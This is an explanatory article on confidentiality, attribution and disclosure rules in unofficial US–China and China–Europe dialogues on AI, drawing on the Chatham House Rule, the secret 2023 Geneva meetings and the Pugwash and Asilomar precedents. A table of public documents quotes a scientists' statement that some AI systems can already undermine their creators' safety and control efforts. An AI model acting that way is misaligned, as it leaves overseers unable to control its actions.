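# Confidentiality and information-sharing rules in track-two dialogues on AI

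## What track-two dialogues on AI are and who takes part

A track-two dialogue is an unofficial meeting at which people from two or more countries discuss a problem that their governments find hard to discuss directly. Dialogues on artificial intelligence (AI) bring together computer scientists, security scholars, retired officers and former diplomats, most often from the United States and China. Topics include autonomous weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the loss of human control over advanced systems. Participants cannot make binding agreements, but they can learn how the other side understands a problem and take ideas home to officials who can act on them.

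Organisers and governments limit what participants may say in the room and what they may repeat outside it, because the participants come from rival states and some of them know things that a rival would like to know. Few organisers publish these rules, which exist largely because of who attends and how close they are to their governments.

### Three tracks, and what "unofficial" means

Track one means official talks between governments. Track two means unofficial talks between people who do not represent their governments but may have ties to them. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials take part in a personal capacity.

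People use the labels more loosely than that. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, a report on a May 2024 meeting, distinguishes the tracks by who runs the talks, with diplomats and other government insiders running track one and non-governmental experts and practitioners running track two. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave a stricter definition in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), limiting track two to former officials and experts without a government affiliation. Read literally, that might exclude some of the people Hass meets from Brookings' Chinese partner, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists research commissioned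 by the Chinese ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance among the centre's activities.

The American participants also have government ties. Colin Kahl, who introduced himself in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) as head of the US delegation, had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general who took part in the Thailand meeting, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. According to DefenseScoop, the US team met Pentagon officials before it left for Thailand and planned to meet them again on its return. One participant said that people usually report back by chatting with old colleagues "over a beer".

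"Unofficial" means that participants have no authority to speak for a government, though they may have close ties to it. A participant may have helped write the government's policy, or may write papers for it now. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, told Hass that governments find this useful because participants can explore where two policies might overlap while the governments keep "total deniability" about the results. The governments can then adopt an idea or drop it.

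The line between track two and track 1.5 is not always clear. A US participant told DefenseScoop about a remark by "a Chinese official" on acceptable error rates in weapons. If "official" was accurate, which it may not have been, a serving official attended that session. Tsinghua CISS recommends that future China–Europe meetings invite people from defence and foreign policy institutions as observers, which would move that series somewhat closer to track 1.5.

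What people say in these dialogues is unlikely to stay among private citizens. The former senior US official whom DefenseScoop interviewed assumed that every meeting included "somebody whose job it is to collect information on us", and did not mind, since the Americans had come to impart information. An engineer who answers a technical question on the spot has more reason to worry than someone who has chosen the message in advance.

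### The main dialogues on AI

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research centre GovAI, reported in September 2026 that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, had counted 12 track-two dialogues on AI between China and the West. The Brookings series is among the longest-running. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, recalled in the Brookings webinar that the idea arose at a forum in July 2019, where Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The first meeting followed in October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, said it was motivated partly by growing talk of an AI arms race at a time when the United States and China had little trust and few channels of communication. Meserole also thought that norms might start between the two leading powers and then spread, as they had with nuclear non-proliferation. According to Brookings' *Laying the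 groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the meetings take place in neutral countries and two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, have paid for them.

Other series involve different people. The International Dialogues on AI Safety gather scientists. The research organisation FAR.AI first housed the project, and its page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* describes the dialogues' subject as extreme risks and the "red lines" that AI development should not cross. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, ran the China–Europe series with CISS. The National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit in New York, has a dialogue on the digital economy.

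| Dialogue | Organisers | Dates | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on AI and national security | Brookings; Tsinghua's CISS | Since October 2019; 11 rounds by January 2025 | Former officials, security scholars, AI experts | Military uses of AI; human control of nuclear weapons; terminology |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Safe AI Forum | Since October 2023; Oxford, Beijing and Venice by September 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | Extreme risks from AI; red lines |
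| China–Europe dialogue on AI and international security | Tsinghua's CISS; Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Four meetings, 2024–2025 | Experts from think tanks, international organisations, technology companies and universities | AI in weapons and military decisions; ways to avoid escalation |
| US–China military AI series | Not named by the participants interviewed | AI on the agenda from about 2018; Thailand, May 2024 | Former officials, retired officers, other experts | Autonomous weapons; testing of military AI |
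| Digital economy dialogue | National Committee on US–China Relations | – | US and Chinese experts | The digital economy |

These meetings vary in how much detail they cover, and participants have described the military series most fully. The former senior official told DefenseScoop that the Chinese side preferred to begin with broad principles, and that the Americans used hypothetical cases to show why principles were not enough. In one, a weapon belonging to "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land" kills a pilot from the other country, and its owner blames the algorithm. The group quickly saw that nobody would believe this unless the owner had already done a lot to show how it made and tested its systems. The talks therefore moved from definitions to a voluntary code of conduct, and then to standards for testing and for investigating accidents. Each step brought them closer to information that armed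 forces usually don't share.

Staff of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, know things about those models that few officials know. Edelman told Hass that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, came out of the private sector with help from universities, so no state has a monopoly on it. Technology companies sent people to the China–Europe series, and staff of US frontier developers met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, in meetings that the organisers kept secret at the time. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier developers set up.

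The people who attend also tend to be more optimistic than people who have negotiated for governments. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of official talks with China, and six people from track-two or AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for government talks on AI. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix security holes in open-source software. The track-two group was more optimistic on nearly every topic. The sample was very small, with all thirteen people found through one researcher's contacts and referrals, but the gap is a reason not to treat agreement in a track-two meeting as a forecast of what governments will accept.

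### Official talks between the United States and China

The unofficial dialogues began before there were any official ones. In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed government talks on AI, and on 14 May 2024 the two sides met in Geneva. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to export controls on chips. The meeting produced no joint statement or project. Both governments described it politely in public, but Hass later called it "shambolic" because each side had arrived with its own idea of the agenda.

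In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said in the Brookings webinar that the Brookings–CISS group had agreed on this principle earlier. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have reached the leaders' agenda in 2023 without track-two work. Both claims are plausible but come from people with a stake in them. The order of events is consistent with track-two influence, but it cannot show that the governments would not have taken these steps on their own.

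The official talks then stopped for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The freeze ended in May 2026, when President Trump visited China and agreed with Xi to start a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

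Progress since then has been quick, at least in what the two governments have announced. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Bessent suggested to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents, with chip controls not up for negotiation. China's commerce ministry said the same week that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit a few days later, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and schedules the next exchange "by" November,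 while the Chinese one calls it an AI dialogue and schedules the exchange "in" November.

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the November round was still due, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but there is no mention of a military pledge (Xiong, *Xi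 meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither account describes a session of the AI dialogue itself. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. As of early December, the two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

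### Two kinds of rule

If the governments do compare testing methods, they will face a difficulty that unofficial meetings already have. A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, and often looks for dangerous abilities. For example, an engineer from a frontier developer might attend a track-two dialogue when her company has just tested whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks, and another participant might ask her how the test went.

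An information-sharing rule determines whether a participant may describe a test during the meeting, while a confidentiality rule covers whether her listeners may repeat what she told them once they have left.

Confidentiality rules and information-sharing rules are easily confused because people call both "keeping things confidential", but neither can replace the other. Suppose a participant describes how her company tested its new model, and no listener ever repeats it. Everyone has followed the confidentiality rule, but a researcher from a rival country now knows how the company tests its models and roughly how capable the new one is. The researcher can use that knowledge at work without telling anyone. The Chatham House Rule, a common confidentiality rule, explicitly allows participants to use what they hear, as long as they do not reveal who said it or who else attended.

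The reverse case is just as common. A former official uses only published facts to argue that her own government's chip policy is a mistake. Even a strict information-sharing rule would allow this, because the facts are already public. But she needs some assurance that newspapers won't attribute the remark to her, and only a confidentiality rule can give her that.

An organiser can therefore set the two rules separately. The strictest information-sharing rule is a public-information rule, which limits discussion to what has already been published. Under it, the engineer could talk about her test only if her company had released the results. A meeting could combine that rule with no confidentiality, or it could let people speak freely but forbid them to repeat anything. Brookings has written that its teams and those of CISS met quietly and "deliberately worked with discretion", which describes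 how they dealt with the outside world but not what they were free to tell each other.

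## Rules on quoting speakers, naming participants and disclosing meetings

Confidentiality rules can cover who made a remark, what was said, who attended the meeting, or the fact that it took place. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may repeat what was said but not identify who said it. In off-the-record talks, they also agree not to publish what was said. Some organisers also withhold the list of participants, and a few have kept a whole meeting secret. These practices are only roughly in order from loosest to strictest, because a dialogue can keep its discussions off the record and still publish the names of everyone who attended.

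### The Chatham House Rule

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, devised its Rule in 1927. Under the current text on its website, participants are "free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of a speaker, "nor that of any other participant". RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide to events at the American research institute Resources for the Future, summarises the Rule as "the people who were there are confidential, but not what they said". An American who hears a good idea from a Chinese professor may therefore repeat it to anyone, or use it in an article, a memo to a government department or a company strategy paper. But she may not say that the idea came from the professor or from someone at that university, or that the professor attended. Participants who did not speak have the same protection.

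An earlier, stricter version of the Rule, which Chatham House (2001) gave to its members, also barred participants from mentioning that they had heard the information at one of the institute's meetings. Chatham House probably dropped this condition in 2002, the date of the last revision according to *Chatham House Rule*, an article in the online encyclopedia Citizendium. Other organisations still use it, including ICDS, an Estonian defence think tank, which lists it on its page *The Chatham House Rule*. Two people can therefore agree to "the Chatham House Rule" and disagree about whether they may say "I heard this at a meeting with Chinese experts last month". In a field with about a dozen such dialogues, an informed listener could learn a lot from that sentence.

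A meeting in two languages has a further problem, because Chatham House treats only the English text of the Rule as definitive and takes no responsibility for misunderstandings that arise from its translations. Its *Code of conduct* advises organisers not to assume that everyone understands the Rule. It also advises them to make clear at the start whether the Rule covers all or part of the meeting, record the agreement in writing, and either read the Rule aloud in full or send it to everyone in advance.

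Chatham House can punish people who break the Rule at its own events. At least two senior managers review a complaint, and they can send a warning letter or, in serious cases, ask the chief executive to end someone's membership. The member then has 21 working days to appeal. Non-members may no longer be welcome. Other organisers cannot rely on these penalties, because Chatham House accepts no responsibility for breaches at events it does not host. Chatham House wrote on its 2001 page that where an organisation has no sanctions, the Rule "depends for its success on being seen as morally binding". The likely penalty in a track-two dialogue is that the organisers do not invite the offender back and former colleagues become more careful about what they say to him.

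At least one organiser of US–China talks that cover AI, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), has stated publicly that it uses the Rule. The New York non-profit held three track-two meetings in May 2026, and the US–China meeting covered frameworks for global AI governance. NCAFP's *Forum on Asia Pacific-Security's Track II Dialogues* (2026) describes the participants as prominent former officials, experts and scholars, and names only the moderator, Susan Thornton.

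The Forum for Cooperation on AI, which is not a US–China dialogue, publishes more of the content of its meetings. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarised its July 2026 meeting, attributing opinions to "several" people or to "more than one participant". They reported that several participants were optimistic about the United Nations' first global dialogue on AI and that others found it too abstract. They did not disclose whether the optimists worked for governments, companies or universities, which would affect how much weight to give their opinion.

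### Off-the-record talks

Chatham House moves a meeting off the record when it considers the Rule too weak. Under its code, information from such a meeting "cannot be used for publication", so removing the speaker's name is not enough. A participant who wants to base an article on an idea from the meeting must find another source for it or ask for permission.

The definition covers only publication. Read literally, it lets a participant tell her employer, a colleague or a government minister what she heard, and even who said it. It also does not prevent anyone from publishing the participants' names.

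The National Committee on US–China Relations and its Chinese partner, the China–US Green Fund, held the eighth round of their digital economy dialogue in Beijing in October 2025, with semiconductors and AI on the agenda. The committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes the discussions as "off-the-record" but lists the delegates with their positions. The Chinese group included the dean of Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits and the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association.

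The document also attributes some opinions to one national side. The Americans recognised that China's controls on rare earths affect the US semiconductor and defence industries, and the Chinese acknowledged that the controls could reduce China's market share. Outsiders cannot tell which delegate made either concession. In this series, then, "off the record" applies to the conversation, and the two delegations decide together what to publish about it. This definition is looser than Chatham House's and probably more useful to the organisers, who want governments to read their recommendations.

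Only the participants enforce an off-the-record rule, and they do so informally, as with the Chatham House Rule. A reporter who was not in the room has not agreed to the rule and can print whatever a participant passes on.

### Withheld names

Under the Chatham House Rule as written, participants may not reveal who else attended. According to Citizendium's article, which draws on Chatham House's guidance, organisers may name speakers to publicise a meeting but may not publish a list of attendees.

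Many people use the term "Chatham House Rule" more loosely than Chatham House does. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends a "Chatham House" norm under which participants do not reveal who said what. It treats the secrecy of the guest list as a separate decision, whereas Chatham House's own rule also forbids identifying other participants. Two organisers could therefore announce the same rule but owe their guests different levels of confidentiality.

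If the organiser withholds the participant list and sets no other rule, participants may repeat what they heard to anyone, as long as they do not reveal who was there. However, everyone in the room knows the names and could disclose them. Guest and colleagues therefore suggest that organisers look for participants who, among other qualities, tend to follow the norms of the dialogue.

Some series need little of this secrecy, at least for their leading members. Edelman and Xiao Qian, who sit on opposite sides of the Brookings–CISS dialogue, discussed it on stage together at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 2026. Hass called this "a powerful visual" in the Brookings podcast. After seven years of meetings, the organisers evidently thought a joint public appearance would do more good than harm.

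Confidentiality can also be temporary. Shanahan and the former senior official who spoke to DefenseScoop before the Thailand meeting asked the reporter to publish nothing until it was over, to "protect the process". The series itself was not secret, but the participants wanted to finish their talks before anyone could comment on them.

### The secret meetings in Geneva

The strictest rule is to tell the public nothing, not even that the meeting took place. Participants can then repeat very little outside the group, because almost any account of what they heard would lead people to ask where they heard it. They may discuss the meeting only with people the organisers have agreed to inform.

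In the best-known AI example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere sent scientists and policy experts to Geneva in July and October 2023 to meet people from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions. They discussed the risks of AI and how to encourage investment in safety research. The meetings became public on 11 January 2024, about six months after the first and three after the second, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

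People who knew about the meetings talked to the Financial Times, and the published accounts show no sign of hacking or interception. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarises the Financial Times story and mentions several sources, including a negotiator who attended the talks and declined to be named. The participants described the talks favourably and said the ultimate aim was to find a scientific path to developing more advanced AI safely. They may have spoken with the organisers' approval, or because they wanted credit for the work.

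The meeting therefore stayed secret only until someone present chose to talk. Il Sole 24 Ore named the three companies and Tsinghua but none of the individuals who went to Geneva. Participants' names may be easier to keep secret than the fact of a meeting, because a reporter can build a story on the names of famous companies, and naming a policy researcher at one of them adds little to it.

Secrecy also affected the press coverage. Both Il Sole 24 Ore and Asia Business Daily put "secret" in their headlines. It is ordinary for scientists to discuss safety with foreign colleagues, and the meetings might have attracted less suspicion if the companies had announced them in a routine press release, though the companies might also have found it harder to persuade people to come.

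### Why organisers want confidentiality

The oldest argument for these rules is that people speak more freely when nobody will quote them. Chatham House explained in 2001 that its Rule allows people "to speak as individuals" and to express opinions that their organisations may not share. Its present code mentions people who feel constrained by a perceived allegiance to a government, a party or an employer. Most participants in a track-two dialogue on AI have at least one such allegiance. A former Pentagon official might think that a US policy on autonomous weapons is badly drafted, and a company scientist might think that the whole industry, including her employer, does too little testing of its models. Neither is likely to say so in front of Chinese counterparts if a newspaper could print the remark with the speaker's name.

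The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Guest and colleagues cite the organisers of the Pugwash conferences, a series of Cold War meetings between scientists, who believed that confidentiality was essential. Organisers are well placed to judge whether a discussion is frank, but they can seldom compare it with the same discussion held without the rule.

Participants also need protection from people at home. Guest and colleagues warn that some observers may regard meeting geopolitical rivals as illegitimate or treacherous, and that officials may think the participants are trying to run foreign policy without permission. Either reaction could damage a participant's career and reduce the influence of AI safety researchers in general. A rule against quoting speakers does little to protect participants from critics who object to their attendance. Participants who fear such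 criticism need the organiser to withhold the list of names.

A third reason for withholding names is that, according to Guest and colleagues, people are more likely to judge an idea on its merits if they don't know where it started. If a well-known advocate of strict regulation suggests a system for reporting AI accidents, opponents of regulation may reject it because of who suggested it. The same would happen in Washington to a proposal from a Chinese state laboratory. Guest and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the guest list, since one controversial participant can make the other participants and everything they discussed look worse.

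This third argument is weaker than it looks because the source of a proposal is sometimes a good reason to examine it more closely. A company that suggests a testing standard may already meet it and know that its competitors do not. Removing the company's name protects the proposal from prejudice, but it also hides the company's possible interest in it.

Guest and colleagues recommended the norm against attributing remarks to speakers, but only suggested that organisers consider withholding participants' names, and said that the answer would vary from case to case. Their advice was for unofficial, mainly technical meetings about catastrophic risks from AI that does not do what its developers intend, with participants from at least the United States and China. They based it on past events, handbooks about track-two diplomacy and their own knowledge of the field, and acknowledged that they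 had little experience of such dialogues. Their recommendations do not show what organisers actually do.

### Pugwash and Asilomar

Guest and colleagues looked for past meetings that resembled a dialogue on AI safety. The two most useful precedents took opposite approaches to confidentiality.

At the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, Soviet and Western scientists discussed limiting nuclear weapons. The organising committee insisted that nobody attribute remarks outside the room. It also set aside small private rooms where delegates could talk without an agenda. There was no formal punishment for indiscretion, but the committee controlled the invitations and kept its distance from people whose behaviour it thought harmful. Organisers of AI dialogues have much the same power today.

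Pugwash did not disclose who said what at its conferences, but this discretion did not give it a good reputation. Some people thought the conferences were too friendly to communism, others thought they were too hostile to it, and both groups ignored the ideas that came out of them. In the 1960s President Johnson's administration avoided dealing with Pugwash because it feared political attacks for talking to "communist stooges", as Guest and colleagues put it. They use this episode to explain why an organiser might hide participants' names from the public even though governments know them. An official may be willing to take a participant's advice until the public learns that the person attended.

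The Asilomar conference of February 1975 was about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that they might accidentally create new diseases. Around 150 people attended, including 16 journalists, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*. Paul Berg, the main organiser, later said that the journalists had contributed to the conference's success. Katja Grace's 2015 case study reports his view that without them it might have looked like "a secretive meeting of scientists" who handed down a conclusion for everyone else to live with.

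Berg had good reason to worry about appearances. The US National Institutes of Health turned the conference's recommendations into guidelines that researchers had to follow to receive its funding. People who have to obey a rule will want to know how it was decided. A track-two dialogue cannot impose rules, so its participants have less need to justify themselves in public, at least until a government adopts one of their ideas.

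Berg's opinion is also only one of many explanations. Grace lists eleven factors that participants and observers considered important at Asilomar, including the fear of legal liability and the small size of the field. The organisers let reporters in but kept control of the message. One working group disagreed with the recommendations, and the organisers would not publish its view at length beside the main text. Sheldon Krimsky, a critic of the conference, suspected that they did not want to appear divided because that might tempt outsiders to take over.

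Guest and colleagues concluded that the case for confidentiality is usually stronger, but that organisers should consider the Asilomar approach if they particularly need wide public legitimacy. That seems right for US–China dialogues. Most of the scientists at Asilomar came from the United States. A Chinese scientist who criticises a government policy in front of American journalists risks considerably more than the embarrassment a biologist at Asilomar risked by speaking carelessly in front of a reporter.

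### A hard case: the remark about error rates

DefenseScoop's anonymous source said that at an earlier session of the Thailand series, the group discussed how often a military AI system could acceptably fail. The source recalled a Chinese official saying that a "75% safety level" would do. The Americans asked whether he really accepted a 25 per cent risk of an accident. He said yes, and asked what the toll would be: "One dead American?" The source thought the official might have been joking, but called the exchange "pretty contentious".

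DefenseScoop did not report whether the series had a confidentiality rule, such as the Chatham House Rule, so the source may not have broken a promise.

The source would have been free to repeat the remark and did not name the speaker, but the label "a Chinese official" is a problem. Journalists often accept that kind of label. Citizendium describes a form of "background" briefing in which a reporter may print someone's affiliation but not their name, as in "a senior government official". The Chatham House Rule, however, covers affiliation too. A government is an affiliation, so on a plain reading the source would have broken the Rule. Under the stricter Chatham House guidance that Citizendium quotes, participants should do nothing that would identify a speaker "explicitly or implicitly". Few serving officials attend unofficial talks, so anyone with a list of the Chinese delegation could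 probably have worked out who this one was.

The source could have said "a participant", which would have satisfied the wording of the Rule but hidden very little, because an American is unlikely to have made that joke. When a meeting has two sides, a remark's content often reveals which side the speaker was on. To be safe, the source would have had to leave out the remark and say only that the group had struggled to agree on an acceptable error rate. DefenseScoop's readers would have lost the detail that showed how far apart some of the participants were.

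The other rules would have given different answers.

| Rule | Could the source have told the reporter? |
|---|---|
| Chatham House Rule, current text | The remark, yes; that a Chinese official made it, no |
| Chatham House Rule, older text | Only without saying that the remark came from the meeting |
| Off the record | No, because the reporter intended to publish it |
| Withheld list of participants, with no other rule | Yes, if readers could not identify the speaker |
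| Secret meeting | No, because the story would reveal the meeting |

Anonymity also had drawbacks for the Chinese official. If he was joking, he cannot correct the record without identifying himself as the speaker. People now treat his remark as evidence of how Chinese officials think about safety, although it rests on one American's memory of one conversation. A transcript with his name on it might have been fairer to him, but he probably would not have made the remark if he had known it would be transcribed.

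### Accountability and credibility

Guest and colleagues concede that confidentiality "may reduce accountability in significant and harmful ways". They think the benefits outweigh this risk for the dialogues they have in mind, but that the balance might be different for meetings between governments.

The Geneva meetings illustrate the objection. One source told the Financial Times that nobody could establish international standards on AI safety unless the people in this group agreed, and that others would be easier to bring on board once they had. If that was true, staff of three companies and some Chinese academics were doing early work on standards that could affect everyone who uses AI. The public could not ask who they were, what they had conceded, or whether they were speaking for themselves or their employers. A scientist who argues that a proposed safety test is impractical may be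 giving an honest technical opinion or trying to save her company money. The other participants can allow for this because they know where she works, but readers of an unattributed summary don't have that information.

Secrecy also has a drawback for participants. Guest and colleagues point out that people can gain credibility when others see them working to make AI safer, which might encourage them to attend and give them more influence afterwards. A statement from unnamed experts is also easier to ignore than one with famous names on it.

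They propose publishing some names and withholding others. Organisers would name the people who have more to gain than lose from being named, and would say that the list is incomplete. A retired general with an established reputation can probably appear on it without much risk. A junior engineer at an AI company or a Chinese academic whose university has to approve the next trip abroad might not want to be named.

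Naming only the participants who agree to it answers the objection about credibility better than the one about accountability. Those who agree are likely to be the most respectable and least controversial members of the group, so a partial list may mislead the public about who was there. It may also expose the others. If a meeting has eight Chinese participants and the organiser names six, an interested reader has only two left to guess.

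When everyone can accept it, the better compromise is to publish every participant's name but not who said what, as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations does. Readers can look up the delegates' employers and judge what interests were represented, while the delegates remain free to disagree with their own side or change their minds. This works for a dialogue on the digital economy among senior people who are used to public life. It would be harder to arrange for a meeting like those in Geneva, where the participants included company scientists and the companies wanted no publicity. For such a meeting, publishing a partial list, or only the names of the organisations, would still be better than disclosing nothing.

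### What governments learn anyway

None of these rules keeps information from governments. The Chatham House Rule allows participants to use what they hear, which includes reporting it to a ministry. An off-the-record rule, as Chatham House defines it, prohibits only publication.

Participants' identities are no easier to keep from governments than what they say. Guest and colleagues thought hiding them was neither possible nor desirable. People travelling to a meeting abroad need passports and often visas, and former officials tend to tell their old departments where they are going. The Soviet Union chose which of its scientists went to Pugwash, briefed them before they left and questioned them when they returned. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants in AI dialogues to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American participants have to theirs, partly because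 Beijing has more influence over universities and companies.

The Geneva meetings were kept secret from the public, but the negotiator who spoke to the Financial Times said that the organisers had briefed the White House and officials from Britain and China beforehand. When the newspaper asked the Chinese embassy in London about the meetings, it said that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance.

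A stricter rule that forbids participants to tell their governments anything would be almost impossible to enforce, because an organiser can only withdraw an invitation, while a government can take away a security clearance, a research grant or a passport. Speakers who want to hide a remark from their own government therefore have to trust every compatriot in the room.

Intelligence services do not follow the rules of a dialogue. DefenseScoop's source assumed they were present and even saw them as a quick way to get a message to Beijing: "it's faster if they write a report and send it directly through their intelligence".

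## What governments and the public are told afterwards

Participants in track-two dialogues brief their own governments, usually in private, and some groups also publish a text that the participants have agreed on. Officials who get a briefing can ask who said what and how firmly. The public sees only the published texts, some of which are much more informative than others.

### Briefing officials

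Participants in the Thailand series have described their briefings in unusual detail. Before leaving, the US team met Pentagon officials from policy and emerging technology offices, according to DefenseScoop. The team hoped to finish a set of proposed standards for testing military AI. At the meeting, it could find out whether any of the standards conflicted with US policy, and the officials could suggest questions to ask the Chinese. DefenseScoop did not report whether they suggested any.

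Some reporting is less formal. A former official having a drink with old colleagues can tell them things nobody would put in a memo, such as which Chinese expert seemed uncomfortable with Beijing's position. But the conversation leaves no record, and the colleagues hear only one person's recollection. The Americans also know little about how their Chinese counterparts report back. The participant who described these conversations to DefenseScoop added only that "you hope the same thing happens on the Chinese side".

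The former senior official was also content to let Chinese intelligence officers carry messages to Beijing. This spares Chinese participants from having to vouch for the message, but the Americans cannot choose what the intelligence officer writes. An officer trained to look for deception might report a sincere proposal for safer weapons as an attempt to slow China's weapons programme. The method is also useful only for messages the Americans have already decided to send.

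The International Dialogues on AI Safety brief officials more openly. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on a statement on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. They met senior Chinese officials again after their talks in Shanghai in July 2025. Chinese officials could question the foreign scientists directly instead of relying on a Chinese participant's account. The organisers announced that the briefings had happened and said that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the statement. They did not name the officials, so outsiders cannot ask them to confirm this.

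### Deniability

Leaving this work to outsiders gives governments what Edelman calls "total deniability". He told Hass in the Brookings podcast that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies of every element". Outside experts can do that work for them. Edelman compared this with a United Nations group of experts on cybersecurity, in which he took part for years. Its members also tried to reach common understandings that governments were free to ignore.

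Suppose American and Chinese experts agree that their countries should warn each other before testing a certain kind of autonomous weapon. If the White House likes the idea, its diplomats can propose it as their own. If Congress objects, a spokesperson can say that private citizens thought of it. The Chinese government has the same choice. Neither government has made an offer that the other turned down, so neither is embarrassed if the idea fails.

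Governments probably don't have total deniability. A government can deny that it proposed an idea, but if its officials met the experts before and after the meeting, it can hardly deny knowing about it. Close contact also makes the other side more likely to treat the experts as covert negotiators. Without any contact, however, an agreement between experts would reveal very little about what either government might accept. A Chinese participant who hears an interesting suggestion from a former Pentagon official therefore has to guess whether the Pentagon is testing the idea or the speaker came up with it independently.

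Organisers sometimes state in writing that a dialogue's output is not official. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the US experts say that their definitions are "in no case" official or authoritative, and that official policy will supersede them. This disclaimer lets the Pentagon disown the glossary, even though the experts copied many of the definitions word for word from Pentagon documents.

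### Four kinds of public document

AI dialogues have published four kinds of document: the glossary, the consensus agreements of the National Committee on US–China Relations, the signed statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the summary of the China–Europe series.

| Document | Are participants named? | Can readers tell who held a view? | Example of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
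| Brookings–CISS glossary, US version (August 2024, with later additions) | No | Only which national team wrote a definition | An existential risk could permanently harm "at least 20% of the world's population" |
| National Committee consensus agreement (October 2025) | Yes, with their positions | Sometimes which delegation held it | No cyberattacks on "the other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure" |
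| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Shanghai statement (July 2025) | Yes, those who signed | Every signatory endorsed the statement | Some AI systems can already "undermine their creators' safety and control efforts" |
| China–Europe summary (April 2026) | No | No | Experts had "differences in priorities and perspectives on certain issues" |

The Brookings–CISS group originally planned to publish a single glossary. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023) still refers to a "joint glossary" and mentions 25 terms that appeared on both sides' lists. According to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), an interim report on the project, the Chinese had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42. In the end, each team published its own definitions. The organisers explained in a Brookings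 commentary that they had not wanted the "lowest common denominator" of a shared definition.

Publishing both versions made the glossary more informative, because readers can see differences that a single agreed definition might have hidden. For example, the Chinese experts divided weapons into "offensive weapons and defensive weapons" in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The American entries on weapons distinguish lethal from non-lethal ones, but not offensive from defensive ones. This could matter in a negotiation, since a government may be less willing to limit a system it regards as defensive.

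The glossary does not explain why the two sides differ. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, said in the Brookings webinar that the experts had used the term "meaningful human control" to explore how each country's technological traditions and "security cultures" affected its thinking. Dong thought this kind of understanding was very important. The American entry has three conditions: operators make informed decisions, they know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and the weapon is tested and its operators trained. Only the participants know which of these conditions the Chinese experts questioned, if any, and what reasons they gave.

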